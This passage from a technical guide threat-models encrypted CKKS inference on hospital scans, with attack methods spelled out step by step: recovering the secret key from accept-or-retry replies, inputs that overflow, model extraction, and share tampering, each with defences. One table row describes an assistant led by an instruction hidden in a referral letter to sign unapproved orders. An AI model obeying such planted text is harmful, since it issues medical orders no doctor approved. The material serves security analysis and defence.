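| Guarantee, and what supports it | Condition | Who could violate it | By what input or observation | How the hospital would notice |
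|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS hides scans from the cloud server. Support: a proof, if a certain mathematical problem is hard | The server learns nothing that depends on decrypting a ciphertext of its own making | The cloud company, or an intruder in its systems | Crafted replies; seeing whether the hospital sends the scan again | A count of failed plausibility checks under each key |
| The decrypted scores are close to what the model would give on the unencrypted scan. Support: error estimates and tests | Pixel values stay within the planned range, and the server runs the agreed model | Whoever supplies the scan; the cloud company | Extreme pixel values; a substituted model | A range check before encryption; test scans with known scores |
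| A signed follow-up order reflects a doctor's decision. Support: a proof for the signature, nothing for the decision | The assistant signs only what a doctor has approved | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | An instruction hidden in a referral letter | A daily comparison of signed orders with the doctors' own notes |

The last column is the hardest to fill in and often the most useful. For a key of the hospitals' size, Bian and colleagues needed about 27,000 replies on average. The key contains about 26,000 bits of information, so each accept-or-retry answer had to carry nearly a full bit. Answers can carry that much only if both are common, which here means that more than a third of the replies, about 10,000, must have failed the check. A hospital that resends scans automatically and keeps no count could miss these failures, but replacing the key after, say, 50 of them would stop the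 attack early.

Test scans work well because the cloud server cannot read encrypted scans, so it cannot easily tell a test scan from a patient's scan. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for one scan in a hundred, five test scans a day would reveal the substitution after about 20 days on average, provided the two models' scores differ visibly. A single substitution aimed at one patient would almost certainly go undetected.

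The condition in the middle row is stricter than it looks. Alexandru and colleagues argue that a CKKS key is safe only for the stated set of computations and range of inputs that its settings were meant for. They were replying to Guo and colleagues, who had recovered keys from OpenFHE despite its noise flooding. In one of those attacks, the library estimated its noise for a sum of n separate ciphertexts, but the attackers added n copies of the same ciphertext, which produces a much larger error. Alexandru and colleagues call this misuse of the library rather than a flaw in it. They aren't neutral, since two of them had worked on the noise defence in an earlier library, PALISADE. Whoever is right, the key's safety depends on the server running only the declared computation, so that condition belongs in the threat model's list.

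Alexandru and colleagues also propose that the encrypting party check that inputs are in range, that the server check that the computation is one of those declared, and that the decrypting party be allowed to withhold a result whose error looks too large. They note that libraries typically include no such checks and rely on users to be disciplined. Against a malicious server, the decrypting party's check carries the same risk as the retry, so a hospital that adds it should behave the same way whether or not the result passes.

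### Where published systems stop

Teams usually base encrypted inference on a published system and may adopt its threat model too. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) describes a toolkit for running image classifiers under CKKS, which is close to what the hospitals do. Its threat model assumes that client and server are both semi-honest, and excludes active attacks, side channels and denial of service.

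*EI-DDLGN* (Yassin, Sayed and Taha, 2026) runs networks of logic gates under TFHE, a homomorphic encryption scheme suited to computing on single bits. It assumes a semi-honest server and states its exclusions more specifically: deviation from the protocol, incorrect computation, denial of service, and leaks through timing, power, caches or hardware. *HE-LRM* (Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) runs recommendation models under homomorphic encryption and also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

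None of the three hides the model from the server. Njungle and colleagues say that their toolkit could be extended to encrypt the model's weights, but they do not pursue this. Yassin and colleagues do not consider model confidentiality. Mahajan and colleagues protect the model from the client, who may know the size of the inputs but not the parameters, and they criticise earlier systems for leaking learned tables to clients. However, they also assume that the client is semi-honest, so their threat model does not cover theft by a client who cheats.

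There are good reasons for these limits, most obviously the amount of computation required. FHEON takes 403 seconds and about 20 GB of memory to classify one small colour image on an ordinary processor, without proving that the server did it correctly. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) reports that a straightforward use of general proof systems would add prohibitive overhead, and that faster specialised ones could not yet handle modern schemes. Running the computation inside attested hardware avoids most of that difficulty but requires trust in the hardware's maker.

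Assuming the same attacker also makes results comparable. Mahajan and colleagues rebuilt a rival method on their own software and hardware. One private table lookup took 9 milliseconds with their method and 165 milliseconds with the rival. The comparison would be much less informative if one of the two methods also had to resist a malicious server.

Finally, the assumption is sometimes true. Viand and colleagues accept it where encryption is used only to satisfy a regulator, or where trusted institutions cooperate on their own data. A cloud provider with a contract, regular audits and a reputation to lose is arguably in a similar position, at least for decisions the company itself makes.

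An intruder can compromise even a trusted party, as Viand and colleagues stress, so the risk goes beyond the company's own decisions. The assumption that the provider will follow the protocol also fits poorly with how researchers present such systems. Njungle and colleagues introduce homomorphic encryption as "a natural defense against untrusted service providers", yet their threat model relies on that assumption. A hospital manager who read only the introduction would expect more protection than the system offers.

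Some exclusions also make more sense in a benchmark than in a hospital. Yassin and colleagues test on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and phishing websites, where an incorrect computation harms nobody, but in the hospital example a correct diagnosis is one of the assets.

Excluding side channels matters less on the server than at the hospital. The server cannot read the scan, so its running time cannot depend on what the scan shows, and Yassin and colleagues' server software never branches on plaintext. The hospital's software decrypts the scores and then acts on them, so its running time could depend on them.

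The team should therefore copy every exclusion from the published system into its own assumption list and note beside it what justifies the exclusion in this deployment. For "the server follows the protocol", the hospitals can list the contract, the count of failed checks and the test scans. For "no side channels", they have nothing to list until someone measures how the decryption software behaves when a check fails.

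## Running a model on homomorphically encrypted data

Two assumptions on the hospitals' list depend on how CKKS works. The first is that the server learns nothing from the decryption of a ciphertext it made itself. The second is that the decrypted scores stay close to those the model would give on the unencrypted scan. Researchers have violated both assumptions without breaking the encryption.

### How CKKS stores numbers

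A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (a, b). The holder of the secret key s decrypts it by computing b − as, which equals the message m plus a small error e, modulo q. This is the relation from the previous section, with b for c₀ and −a for c₁. In practice each letter except q stands for a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, but single numbers show the mechanism. Let q = 101, s = 5, a = 37, m = 20 and e = 2. Then b = as + m + e = 207, which is 5 modulo 101, so the server receives only the pair (37, 5). The key holder computes 5 − 37·5 = −180, which is 22 modulo 101 and close enough to 20.

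The server can add such ciphertexts, multiply them, and rotate the list of numbers inside one. CKKS handles fractions by multiplying each number by a scale Δ and rounding to a whole number. With Δ = 2^40, for example, 0.5 becomes 2^39. The product of two scaled numbers has scale Δ², so the server divides by Δ after each multiplication, and each division uses up part of the modulus. A ciphertext therefore allows only a limited number of successive multiplications, unless the server refreshes it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

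Every coefficient of the scaled message has to stay between −q/2 and q/2. In the settings that Bian and colleagues tested at the hospitals' ring dimension, q is about 2^45 by the end of the computation and Δ is 2^40, which leaves room for values up to 16. If all 8,192 slots of a ciphertext hold the number 20, the hospital decrypts −12, because 20 and −12 differ by q/Δ = 32. When the slots hold different numbers, a single coefficient that wraps around can shift slots throughout the ciphertext by up to 32, because each slot depends on every coefficient of the polynomial. The server cannot detect the wraparound, and the decryption software raises no error.

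### Why activation functions need a range

A neural network alternates weighted sums with activation functions. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. CKKS cannot test whether a number is negative, so designers replace ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. The polynomial can approximate ReLU closely only over an interval chosen in advance.

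The best quadratic approximation to ReLU on the interval from −4 to 4 is p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.125x², with a maximum error of 0.25.

| x | ReLU(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 180.25 |
| −8 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.25 |
| 40 | 40 | 220.25 |

Errors outside the interval compound from layer to layer. Suppose a network has six layers that only apply the activation to a number and pass on the result. For an input of 8, ReLU would return 8 at every layer, but the polynomial returns 12.25, then about 25, 92, 1,099, 151,000 and 2.9 billion. Even an input of 4, at the edge of the planned range, leaves the first layer as 4.25, which is outside the range of the second, and reaches about 13 after six layers. A designer who sets the range of a later layer therefore has to allow for the errors of earlier ones.

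A higher-degree polynomial is more accurate over a wide interval but needs more multiplications. Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, report that activation inputs in large networks often span hundreds. One earlier approximation of ReLU chained polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29, for an overall degree of more than 10,000. Baruch and colleagues instead keep these inputs small by adding a penalty for large values to the training objective. They then measure the remaining ranges on a held-back sample of the training data and fit low-degree polynomials over those ranges. They recommend GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that polynomials approximate more easily.

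Measuring ranges on sample data is the usual method, but such a range is reliable only for inputs that resemble the sample.

### Legitimate inputs that overflow

In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested how often ordinary-looking inputs leave the sampled ranges. Their threat model has no attacker, only an honest user whose image happens to cause an overflow. They set a digit classifier's ranges using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested it on unaltered images from another collection, USPS, and 5.18% of them overflowed. A hospital's data can change in much the same way when it buys a new scanner.

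They also wrote an algorithm that searches for overflows near a given image.

1. Start with an ordinary image and allow small rotations, shifts and added noise.
2. Run the altered image through the original network. The polynomial version is too unstable for this step, but the values inside the two networks stay close until one leaves its range.
3. Measure how far the inputs to the activations lie from the centres of their planned ranges, and use gradients to find the change to the image that increases this distance fastest.
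4. Make the change, bring the alterations back within the permitted limits, and repeat.

| Network | Permitted alterations | Unaltered inputs that overflow | Inputs that overflow after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Up to 15% of each feature's range | 0% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation by 23°, shift by 20%, noise of 5/255 | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR10, smaller network | Rotation by 17°, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 0.10% |
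| CIFAR10, larger network | Rotation by 17°, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 46.70% |

CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The figure of roughly 47% in Kern and colleagues' abstract comes from the larger network alone, and the smaller one almost never overflowed under the same alterations. So the hospitals can't use either figure and would have to run the search on their own classifier. The percentages also count range violations in an unencrypted polynomial network. Kern and colleagues repeated the test under real CKKS encryption only for some of the digit images, where every violation corrupted the result. For the photographs, 47% may be somewhat too high, because a slight violation may not corrupt the result if the ciphertext has spare capacity.

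All of these altered images have legal pixel values, so they would pass the pre-encryption check in the hospitals' assumption list. That check therefore stops only the crudest overflows.

To cause overflows deliberately, an attacker would need gradients, and therefore a copy of the model or a close approximation. Each of the twelve hospitals has a copy because it keeps the last jointly trained version. An outside clinic doesn't, but it could still send scans from an unusual machine and see which patients get no result.

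### Certified ranges and their price

Kern and colleagues propose replacing sampled ranges with proven ones. A verification program works through the network layer by layer, calculating bounds on the input to each activation that hold for every permitted image. The designer fits a polynomial to the activation over that interval, bounds the polynomial's error, and includes that error when calculating the next layer's bounds. Each neuron gets its own polynomial because the proven ranges differ widely within a layer. None of the networks they built this way can overflow on a permitted input.

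Proven ranges are wider than sampled ones, so they require higher-degree polynomials. The larger CIFAR10 network classified 77.28% of test images correctly before conversion. The certified version classified 75.13% correctly with polynomials of degree 247 and 65.20% with degree 119. The higher degree increased the time for one encrypted classification from 167 to 191 seconds. The digit classifiers lost practically no accuracy when certified.

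All the certified image classifiers used a ring dimension of 2^17, eight times the hospitals' 2^14. Their images were also much smaller. A CIFAR10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, compared with 262,144 in a hospital scan. Kern and colleagues expect their bounds to become loose for the deeper networks commonly used for image classification, so a certified classifier for full-size scans is probably not yet feasible. The hospitals could shrink the scans or use the overflow search as a test, though this test would prove nothing about the images it did not try.

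A network that never overflows may still give different answers from the original. For the larger CIFAR10 network, the proven limit on the difference between original and certified scores is 18.64, which is too loose to be useful because the scores ranged only from about −15 to 20. For a four-layer digit classifier, the limit was 0.0003. The proof also leaves out the encryption error, which Kern and colleagues measured on samples. It covers only permitted inputs, so the pixel check is still needed, and it assumes that the server runs the certified computation.

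### Recovering a key from accepted and rejected replies

A hospital that cannot rule out overflow will want to check the scores it decrypts. In Bian and colleagues' attack, the client accepts a reply if every slot lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise asks again. The server can observe only whether the client accepts or asks again.

A crude attack shows why this bit depends on the key. The server guesses a key u, picks a large t, and changes an honest ciphertext (a, b) to (a + t, b + ut). Decryption then gives the old result plus t(u − s). If u matches the real key s, this extra term is zero and the client accepts, while a wrong guess adds a huge error. But the hospitals use uniform ternary keys, in which each of the 16,384 coefficients is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so guessing the whole key at once would take up to 3^16,384 attempts.

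The real attack tests one coefficient at a time. The server needs the client's public encryption key and public rotation keys, the latter of which let it rearrange the numbers inside a ciphertext. With these keys, the server can run a coefficient-to-slot transform, a standard operation that moves the hidden polynomial's coefficients into the slots, where the client's check applies.

1. The public encryption key is a pair (a, b) with b = as + e, which makes it an encryption of zero. The server subtracts Δ from a. The new pair decrypts to b − (a − Δ)s = Δs + e, so the server now holds an encryption of the secret key.
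2. The server applies the transform. The key's coefficients now sit in the slots of two ciphertexts, 8,192 in each.
3. It multiplies one of these ciphertexts by a list that has 4 in a chosen slot and 0 in all the others. The chosen slot now holds four times one key coefficient.
4. It adds a fresh encryption of zero. This changes every number in the ciphertext but leaves the message as it was.
5. It returns the ciphertext as if it contained scores. If the coefficient is 0, every slot is close to 0 and the hospital accepts. If the coefficient is 1 or −1, one slot holds 4 or −4 and the hospital sends the scan again.
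6. For each coefficient that turned out not to be 0, the server repeats the test after subtracting an encryption of 4 from the chosen slot. A coefficient of 1 now gives 0, which the hospital accepts, and −1 gives −8, which it rejects.

The first pass took 16,384 queries. About two thirds of the coefficients are nonzero, so the second pass took another 10,929 on average, for a total of 27,313. Bian and colleagues ran the attack 50 times at this ring dimension, using the open-source library Lattigo, and recovered the complete key every time. Each run took about eight and a half minutes on one processor thread, but the simulated client answered immediately, so this is a poor guide to how long an attack on a live system would take.

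The hospitals' own traffic gives a better estimate of how long the attack would take. If a hospital sends 300 new scans a day and automatically resends any that fail the check, the attack would take about five weeks. The server can answer a resent scan with its next query, so rejections don't slow the attack, and only the 10,900 or so accepted queries use up new scans. Doctors might not notice anything wrong, because the server can add its test to an honest result, and the scores are correct whenever the hospital accepts such a reply.

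Sparse keys, in which only a few coefficients are non-zero, can be recovered much faster. The server puts 4 in many slots at once, and the hospital's reaction shows whether any of the corresponding coefficients is non-zero. If so, the server halves the group and tests again. For a key with 128 non-zero coefficients, this took 1,469 queries, or less than five days at 300 a day. The server then works out the signs from the public key without further queries. This last step took 25 minutes in a smaller ring, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the number of non-zero coefficients.

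Viand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practical key-recovery attacks existed for all major homomorphic schemes, and Bian and colleagues call the existence of such a break unsurprising. Their attack on CKKS is new in how few queries it needs, within about 5% of the theoretical minimum for uniform ternary keys, and in the disguise in step 4. Earlier attacks on other schemes sent many slight variations of one ciphertext, which a client could spot in its logs, whereas each query in this attack looks like a new ciphertext.

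### The conditions for the attack

Three conditions must all hold.

- The client decrypts ciphertexts that the server supplies.
- It checks whether the decrypted values are acceptable, for instance whether they lie in a certain range.
- The outcome of the check affects something the server can observe, such as a retry, an error or a later message.

The hospitals meet all three. Whether the server also has suitable rotation keys depends on the software. Clients normally publish them if the computation uses bootstrapping or converts between coefficients and slots, but some simpler applications publish too few for the transform. Publishing fewer keys is not a reliable defence, since two or three can be enough. A server that can rotate by one slot can repeat the operation to rotate by any number. The transform also uses a special rotation key called the conjugation key, which the hospitals could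 withhold if the classifier doesn't need it. The published attack would then not apply, but nobody has shown that the hospitals would be safe.

Checking only the few slots that hold scores would probably not help either, because the same rotation keys let the server move any coefficient of the secret key into one of those slots.

### Hiding the hospital's reaction

Bian and colleagues recommend removing the third condition. The client should respond the same way whether or not the result passes, and handle failures internally.

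The hospitals would lose little by giving up the retry. Overflow depends on the scan and the polynomials, so the same scan will overflow again. A hospital could pass the failed scan to a radiologist and send nothing further to the server. To keep retries for other kinds of failure, it could send every scan twice regardless of the first result, which would double the computation.

The cloud company can see another reaction besides the retry. It also hosts the assistant, and the hospital forwards scores to the assistant only if they pass the check. The company cannot read these messages, but it can see whether one arrives shortly after each reply, and the attack needs only that information. So the hospital has to send the assistant a message of the same length at the same time whether or not the scores pass, with a hidden marker for "no result" when they fail.

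Three other defences have serious drawbacks. Adding noise to the decrypted result is the standard defence against a different attack, described below. Here, the noise would have to be at least 3 to disguise the difference between the forbidden value, 4, and the permitted maximum, 1, and noise that large would make the client reject honest results too. Switching to another kind of polynomial ring does not help if an equivalent transform exists there. Requiring the server to prove that it ran the agreed computation would stop the attack in principle, but would take a lot of computing time.

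### What a limit of 100 rejections gives away

Where some reaction remains visible, Bian and colleagues suggest limiting the number of rejections under each key. They don't give a specific limit, but one can be tested against the attack's figures.

In the full attack, a key coefficient of 0 causes no rejections, 1 causes one and −1 causes two. For a uniform ternary key, this averages one rejection per coefficient, or about 16,400 in all, which is 60% of the queries. About 10,930 of the rejections occur in the first pass and the rest in the second. If the hospital replaces its key after 100 rejections, the server will have learned about 100 of the 16,384 coefficients, or 0.6% of the key.

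Better-chosen questions might extract more from each rejection, but the total is bounded. A sequence of 27,313 replies with at most 100 rejections can take about 2^950 forms, so it reveals at most about 950 bits of a key that contains about 26,000, the equivalent of 600 coefficients. The server would still have to find nearly 15,800 others, which should be almost as hard as finding them all, so a limit of 100 rejections looks safe for uniform keys.

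The same limit does not protect sparse keys. The server can test one coefficient at a time, as in the first pass above, instead of using the more efficient group tests. With 128 non-zero coefficients, this takes 16,384 queries but causes only 128 rejections. By the hundredth rejection, the server has found 100 of the 128 non-zero positions and has only about 3,700 coefficients left to test. Standard lattice reduction could probably recover the rest from the public key.

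Limiting the total number of replies would help, because each reply reveals at most one bit. But the sparse key contains only about 1,200 bits, so the limit would have to be a few hundred replies, or about one day's scans. Changing the key also requires generating and uploading new evaluation keys, so it is simpler to use uniform keys.

### How honest overflows could hide an attack

Limits of this kind work only if honest rejections are rare. The following is an inference from the two sets of results, since neither paper tests the combination.

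If the hospital's scans overflow as often as the unaltered USPS digits did, at 5.18%, then 300 scans a day would produce 15 or 16 rejections daily. The hospital would reach its limit of 100 within a week with no attacker involved. At the 47% that Kern and colleagues reached by searching, it would reach the limit within the first day. The staff would then either change keys constantly or raise the limit, and they would probably raise it.

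An attack on a uniform key is still easy to detect with a higher limit, because a rejection rate of 60% stands out against 5%. The slow attack on a sparse key is much harder to detect. At 300 queries a day, it takes 55 days and adds two or three rejections to the usual 15 or 16 a day, which is less than the normal daily variation. The hospital could detect the attack from the two-month total only if it knew precisely how often honest queries overflow.

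An outside clinic can make this worse, on purpose or not, by sending scans that are likely to cause overflows. Reducing overflows therefore protects the secret key as well as the service to patients. If honest computations are almost never rejected, the hospital can investigate after five or ten rejections.

### Key recovery from released scores

The reaction attack needs a server that cheats, while Li and Micciancio's attack of 2021 needs only a ciphertext and its full decrypted result.

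The small example from the start of this section shows how. The server holds (37, 5), and the hospital releases the decrypted value, 22. Since b − as = 22, the server can compute 37s = 5 − 22 = −17, which is 84 modulo 101. Multiplying by 71 undoes multiplication by 37, because 37·71 = 2,627 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. So s = 84·71 modulo 101, which is 5, the secret key. If the hospital had released the exact message, 20, the same calculation would have given the wrong key, 46. With single numbers, an attacker could try every small error, but with 16,384 unknown errors, recovering the key is the hard problem on which the security of CKKS rests.

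Exact schemes are safe from this attack only if they never decrypt incorrectly, because whether a result is wrong depends on the hidden error. In 2024, researchers used such failures to extend key recovery to exact schemes. According to Bian and colleagues, one such attack, which targets bootstrapping, requires only knowing which slots came out correctly. This is still more information than the one bit per ciphertext used in the reaction attack, but the attacker can get it from ciphertexts that were honestly encrypted and computed.

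Noise flooding is the usual remedy. The previous section's bound, √(qn)/(2γ), covers q results of n values each, with noise γ times as wide as the largest error. A simpler proof adds up the loss from each release separately and gives q√n/(2γ), which for 100,000 releases would require noise about 316 times as wide to achieve the same bound. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different measure of the loss, over the whole sequence and converting the total to a probability only once.

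How much the added noise harms the results depends on the error in the encrypted computation. Suppose a hospital passes 100,000 results a year to the assistant, each with ten scores, and wants this to raise an attacker's chance of winning the IND-CPA-D game by at most one percentage point. Then γ must be √(100,000·10)/(2·0.01) = 50,000. Kern and colleagues measured errors of up to about 10^−7 in their digit classifiers, so the noise there would be about 50,000·10^−7 = 0.005, which is harmless for scores that range over tens. In their CIFAR10 networks the errors reached about 10^−4, so the noise would be about 5. The scores there lie between roughly −15 and 20, so this noise would change many of the answers.

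Replacing the key every month would cut the noise in that case to about 1.4. The hospital could also choose larger encryption parameters, which reduce the original error but slow the computation. Rounding the scores is less demanding than either, but it lacks the same proof, because a score near a rounding boundary rounds up or down depending on the hidden error and so still reveals something about the key.

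## Stealing a model through private inference

A client could use the encrypted service to reconstruct the vendor's tuned model. It can attempt this model extraction by analysing the scores it is entitled to read. In some protocols, the server hands part of the computation to the client, which can then also tamper with intermediate values. Cryptography can prevent the tampering but not the analysis, so the assumption list needs a row for each.

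### Reading the weights off the scores

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) pointed out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that work on private inference often implicitly assumes that a model's answers reveal little about it. They tested this assumption on networks that use ReLU. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes.

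A simple example is a network with two inputs and one neuron, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 6) + 1. The attacker knows this structure but none of the weights or biases.

1. The attacker queries f(0, 0) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1, so the slope along x₁ is 0 there. Further along, f(3, 0) = 7 and f(4, 0) = 13, so the slope is 6. The two straight lines meet at x₁ = 2, which means that the neuron switches on at the point (2, 0).
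2. Next come the slopes along x₂. On the left, f(1, 1) = 1, so the slope is 0. On the right, f(3, 1) = 5, so it is −2.
3. Crossing the switching point changed the slopes by 6 and −2. Each change equals one of the neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weight, so the input weights are in the ratio 1 to −1/3.
4. The neuron's input is zero at (2, 0). With weights of 1 and −1/3, its bias must be −2.
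5. The output is flat on the left, so the neuron is active on the right, which settles the sign.

After six queries the attacker has 6·ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 − 2) + 1. The parameters differ from the originals, but the two functions agree on every input because ReLU(3t) = 3·ReLU(t).

In a larger network, many neurons are active at once. Usually only one switches at a given point, while the others contribute equally on both sides and cancel out of the difference. The attacker finds switching points by binary search along random lines, recovers the first layer, and then works on the second. Errors grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, an error of 10^−6 in the first layer became 10^−4 in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third, so they added a step to refine the recovered weights. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about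 3 million queries (2^21.5). The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25.

They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees complete scores computed in 64-bit arithmetic. In the general case, working out the signs also took time exponential in the number of neurons.

### Progress since 2020

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed the exponential step and reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues note in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that those experiments started from weights whose absolute values were known. By their account, no method could efficiently recover parameters beyond the third hidden layer. Their attack ran from start to finish on networks with eight layers of eight neurons, and matched the output to within 0.036% on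 73% of the input space.

A service can hide the slopes by returning only the predicted label. But the boundary between two labels also bends wherever a neuron switches, and an attacker can search for those bends. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind to produce an equivalent copy. Carlini and other colleagues published a method in 2025 that they said ran in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), arguing that a neuron that is almost always active produces hardly any bends, and that finding one becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They proposed recovering such neurons from their effect on the next layer instead.

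The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, have since carried out the whole attack on trained networks. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they extracted classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, using between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. The copies chose the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure is a poor guide to agreement on real images.

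Other researchers are relaxing the remaining assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up label-only extraction by several orders of magnitude and extends it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who don't know the architecture. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), however, the earlier attacks don't apply to larger convolutional models that compute in 16-bit arithmetic.

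The hospitals' classifier has some further protection by accident. It uses polynomials in place of ReLU, and Carlini and colleagues say that an activation without straight segments would defeat their attack. CKKS results also contain small errors, which probably make fine measurements harder. The vendor shouldn't rely on these protections for long, since researchers published an attack on networks with non-linear activations at CRYPTO 2026. The server can't easily return only labels, because CKKS has no direct way to pick the larger of two encrypted scores.

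A thief may not need the exact weights. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) lists several methods that train a substitute on the model's answers in its comparison of published attacks. The better ones need less than one query per parameter and work on networks of any depth, though the substitute only resembles the original.

### Tampering with shared values

Many private-inference systems are hybrids that use homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and secure two-party computation for the activations, which lets them compute ReLU itself instead of a polynomial approximation. Between the two stages they use secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking parts that reveal it only when added together.

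Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 20 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The server holds the sum encrypted. It picks a random number, 73, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the client, who decrypts it to get 48, which is 20 − 73 modulo 101. The client's share is 48 and the server's is 73. Both parties enter their shares into a two-party protocol that computes ReLU and returns new shares of the answer. The client encrypts its new share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share, and the next layer begins.

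A client that follows the rules learns nothing from 48. But if a client enters 53 instead, the protocol computes ReLU of 25, because 53 + 73 is 25 modulo 101. The client has added 5 to a number it cannot see, and the server cannot detect the change. The client can shift any value entering or leaving any activation this way.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a client extracts a whole model by shifting values inside the network so that it behaves linearly. The client adds a large positive number before each ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged, and subtracts it afterwards. Each score in an answer then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights, so an answer with ten scores provides enough equations to recover about ten parameters. The attack took 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's answers.

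Chen and Fan's attack needs only labels. Suppose the target neuron has a bias of −0.7 and a weight of 0.4 on one of its inputs.

1. The client subtracts a large amount from every value entering the previous ReLU layer, so all its outputs become zero. The target neuron now receives only its bias.
2. The client adjusts values near the end of the network until two labels are almost exactly tied. Any change in the scores will now break the tie.
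3. It adds a growing amount to the target neuron's value. The ReLU returns 0 while the total is negative, so the tie holds until the amount passes 0.7. The bias is therefore −0.7.
4. It sets one of the neuron's inputs to 2 and finds a new tie. The neuron now receives 2·0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. Since this is positive, the client subtracts a growing amount before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, and the tie breaks at 0.1.
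5. The weight is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4.

The attack recovers each layer independently, so errors do not build up with depth. Chen and Fan tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, and needed 45.8 queries per parameter on average.

| Method | What the client receives | Parameters in the network | Total queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changes, rules followed | Scores | 100,480 | 3 million | 30 |
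| Bends in the label boundary, rules followed | Label | About 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Altered shares | Scores | Varies | Varies | 1 divided by the number of scores |
| Altered shares | Label | 11.7 million | 536 million | 46 |

The networks differ too much for a precise comparison, but tampering clearly needs far fewer queries than the other label-only attacks. Extracting all of ResNet-18 would still take almost 5,000 years at 300 queries a day. The danger is in extracting a single layer. If a vendor had tuned only the last layer of a two-label ResNet-18, 513 numbers would determine how that layer chooses between the labels. At the average rate, a client could recover them with about 23,500 queries, which would take eleven weeks.

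The hospitals' CKKS classifier is not vulnerable to this attack, because the server returns nothing until the computation is complete. However, a team that has trouble with overflow might reasonably switch to a hybrid protocol to avoid the polynomials, which would expose the model to this attack from clients.

A subtler weakness of CKKS is that the error in a returned ciphertext depends partly on the server's weights, and the hospital holds the decryption key. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) requires the encryption in its protocol to have function privacy, meaning that a returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation beyond its result. CKKS does not provide this by default, so the assumption list should record whether the server adds enough random noise to hide this error.

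### What protection costs

Lehmkuhl and colleagues built a protocol, also called Muse, that assumes a semi-honest server and a malicious client. A reputable company may well run the server honestly, but nobody can guarantee that thousands of clients will all be honest.

Muse prevents tampering by authenticating the shares. The server chooses a secret number α, and for each shared value y the two parties also hold shares of αy. A client that adds 5 to y must also add 5α to αy, or the check will fail. The client doesn't know α, so it has to guess. A guess would succeed about once in a hundred attempts if the arithmetic were modulo 101, but real protocols use a much larger modulus.

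Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that Muse is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that resist malicious clients. Xu and colleagues report that it still needs at least 15 times the computation and communication of DELPHI, a similar protocol for semi-honest parties, and they attribute almost 99% of the communication to the activations.

Chandran, Gupta and colleagues redesigned that part in *SIMC*. Their *Artifact Appendix* reports 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and speeds up to 11.4 times higher, while Xu and colleagues credit SIMC with an overall improvement of at least four times. SIMC 2.0 runs another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on standard image classifiers. With the factor of four, these ratios put SIMC 2.0's resource use at roughly 0.9 to 1.6 times DELPHI's. This estimate is rough because the ratios come from different tests and mix computation with communication,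 but it suggests that the factor of 15 is out of date as an argument against protecting a hybrid system.

None of these protocols limits what a client can learn from the answers or protects against a cheating server. To detect cheating, the client in *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) submits several copies of each real query, shuffled together with public samples whose correct labels it knows. If a hospital mixes three copies of one scan with seven public scans, the server can falsify that scan's result unnoticed only by altering exactly those three answers, and its chance of picking them is 1 in 120.

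Unlike the daily test scans proposed earlier, the copies can expose a single falsified result. They don't catch a server that runs every scan through the same corrupted model, one that is wrong only on scans with a chosen pattern. The hospital must also hide the outcome of the comparison, or the server gains the kind of oracle that revealed the CKKS key.

Dong and colleagues report that Fusion is 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol secure against malicious parties. Fusion took 8.7 minutes and about 10 GiB of communication to classify a full-size photograph with ResNet50 over a simulated long-distance network. But it assumes a semi-honest client, so it would not protect a vendor against altered shares.

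### Losing sight of the queries

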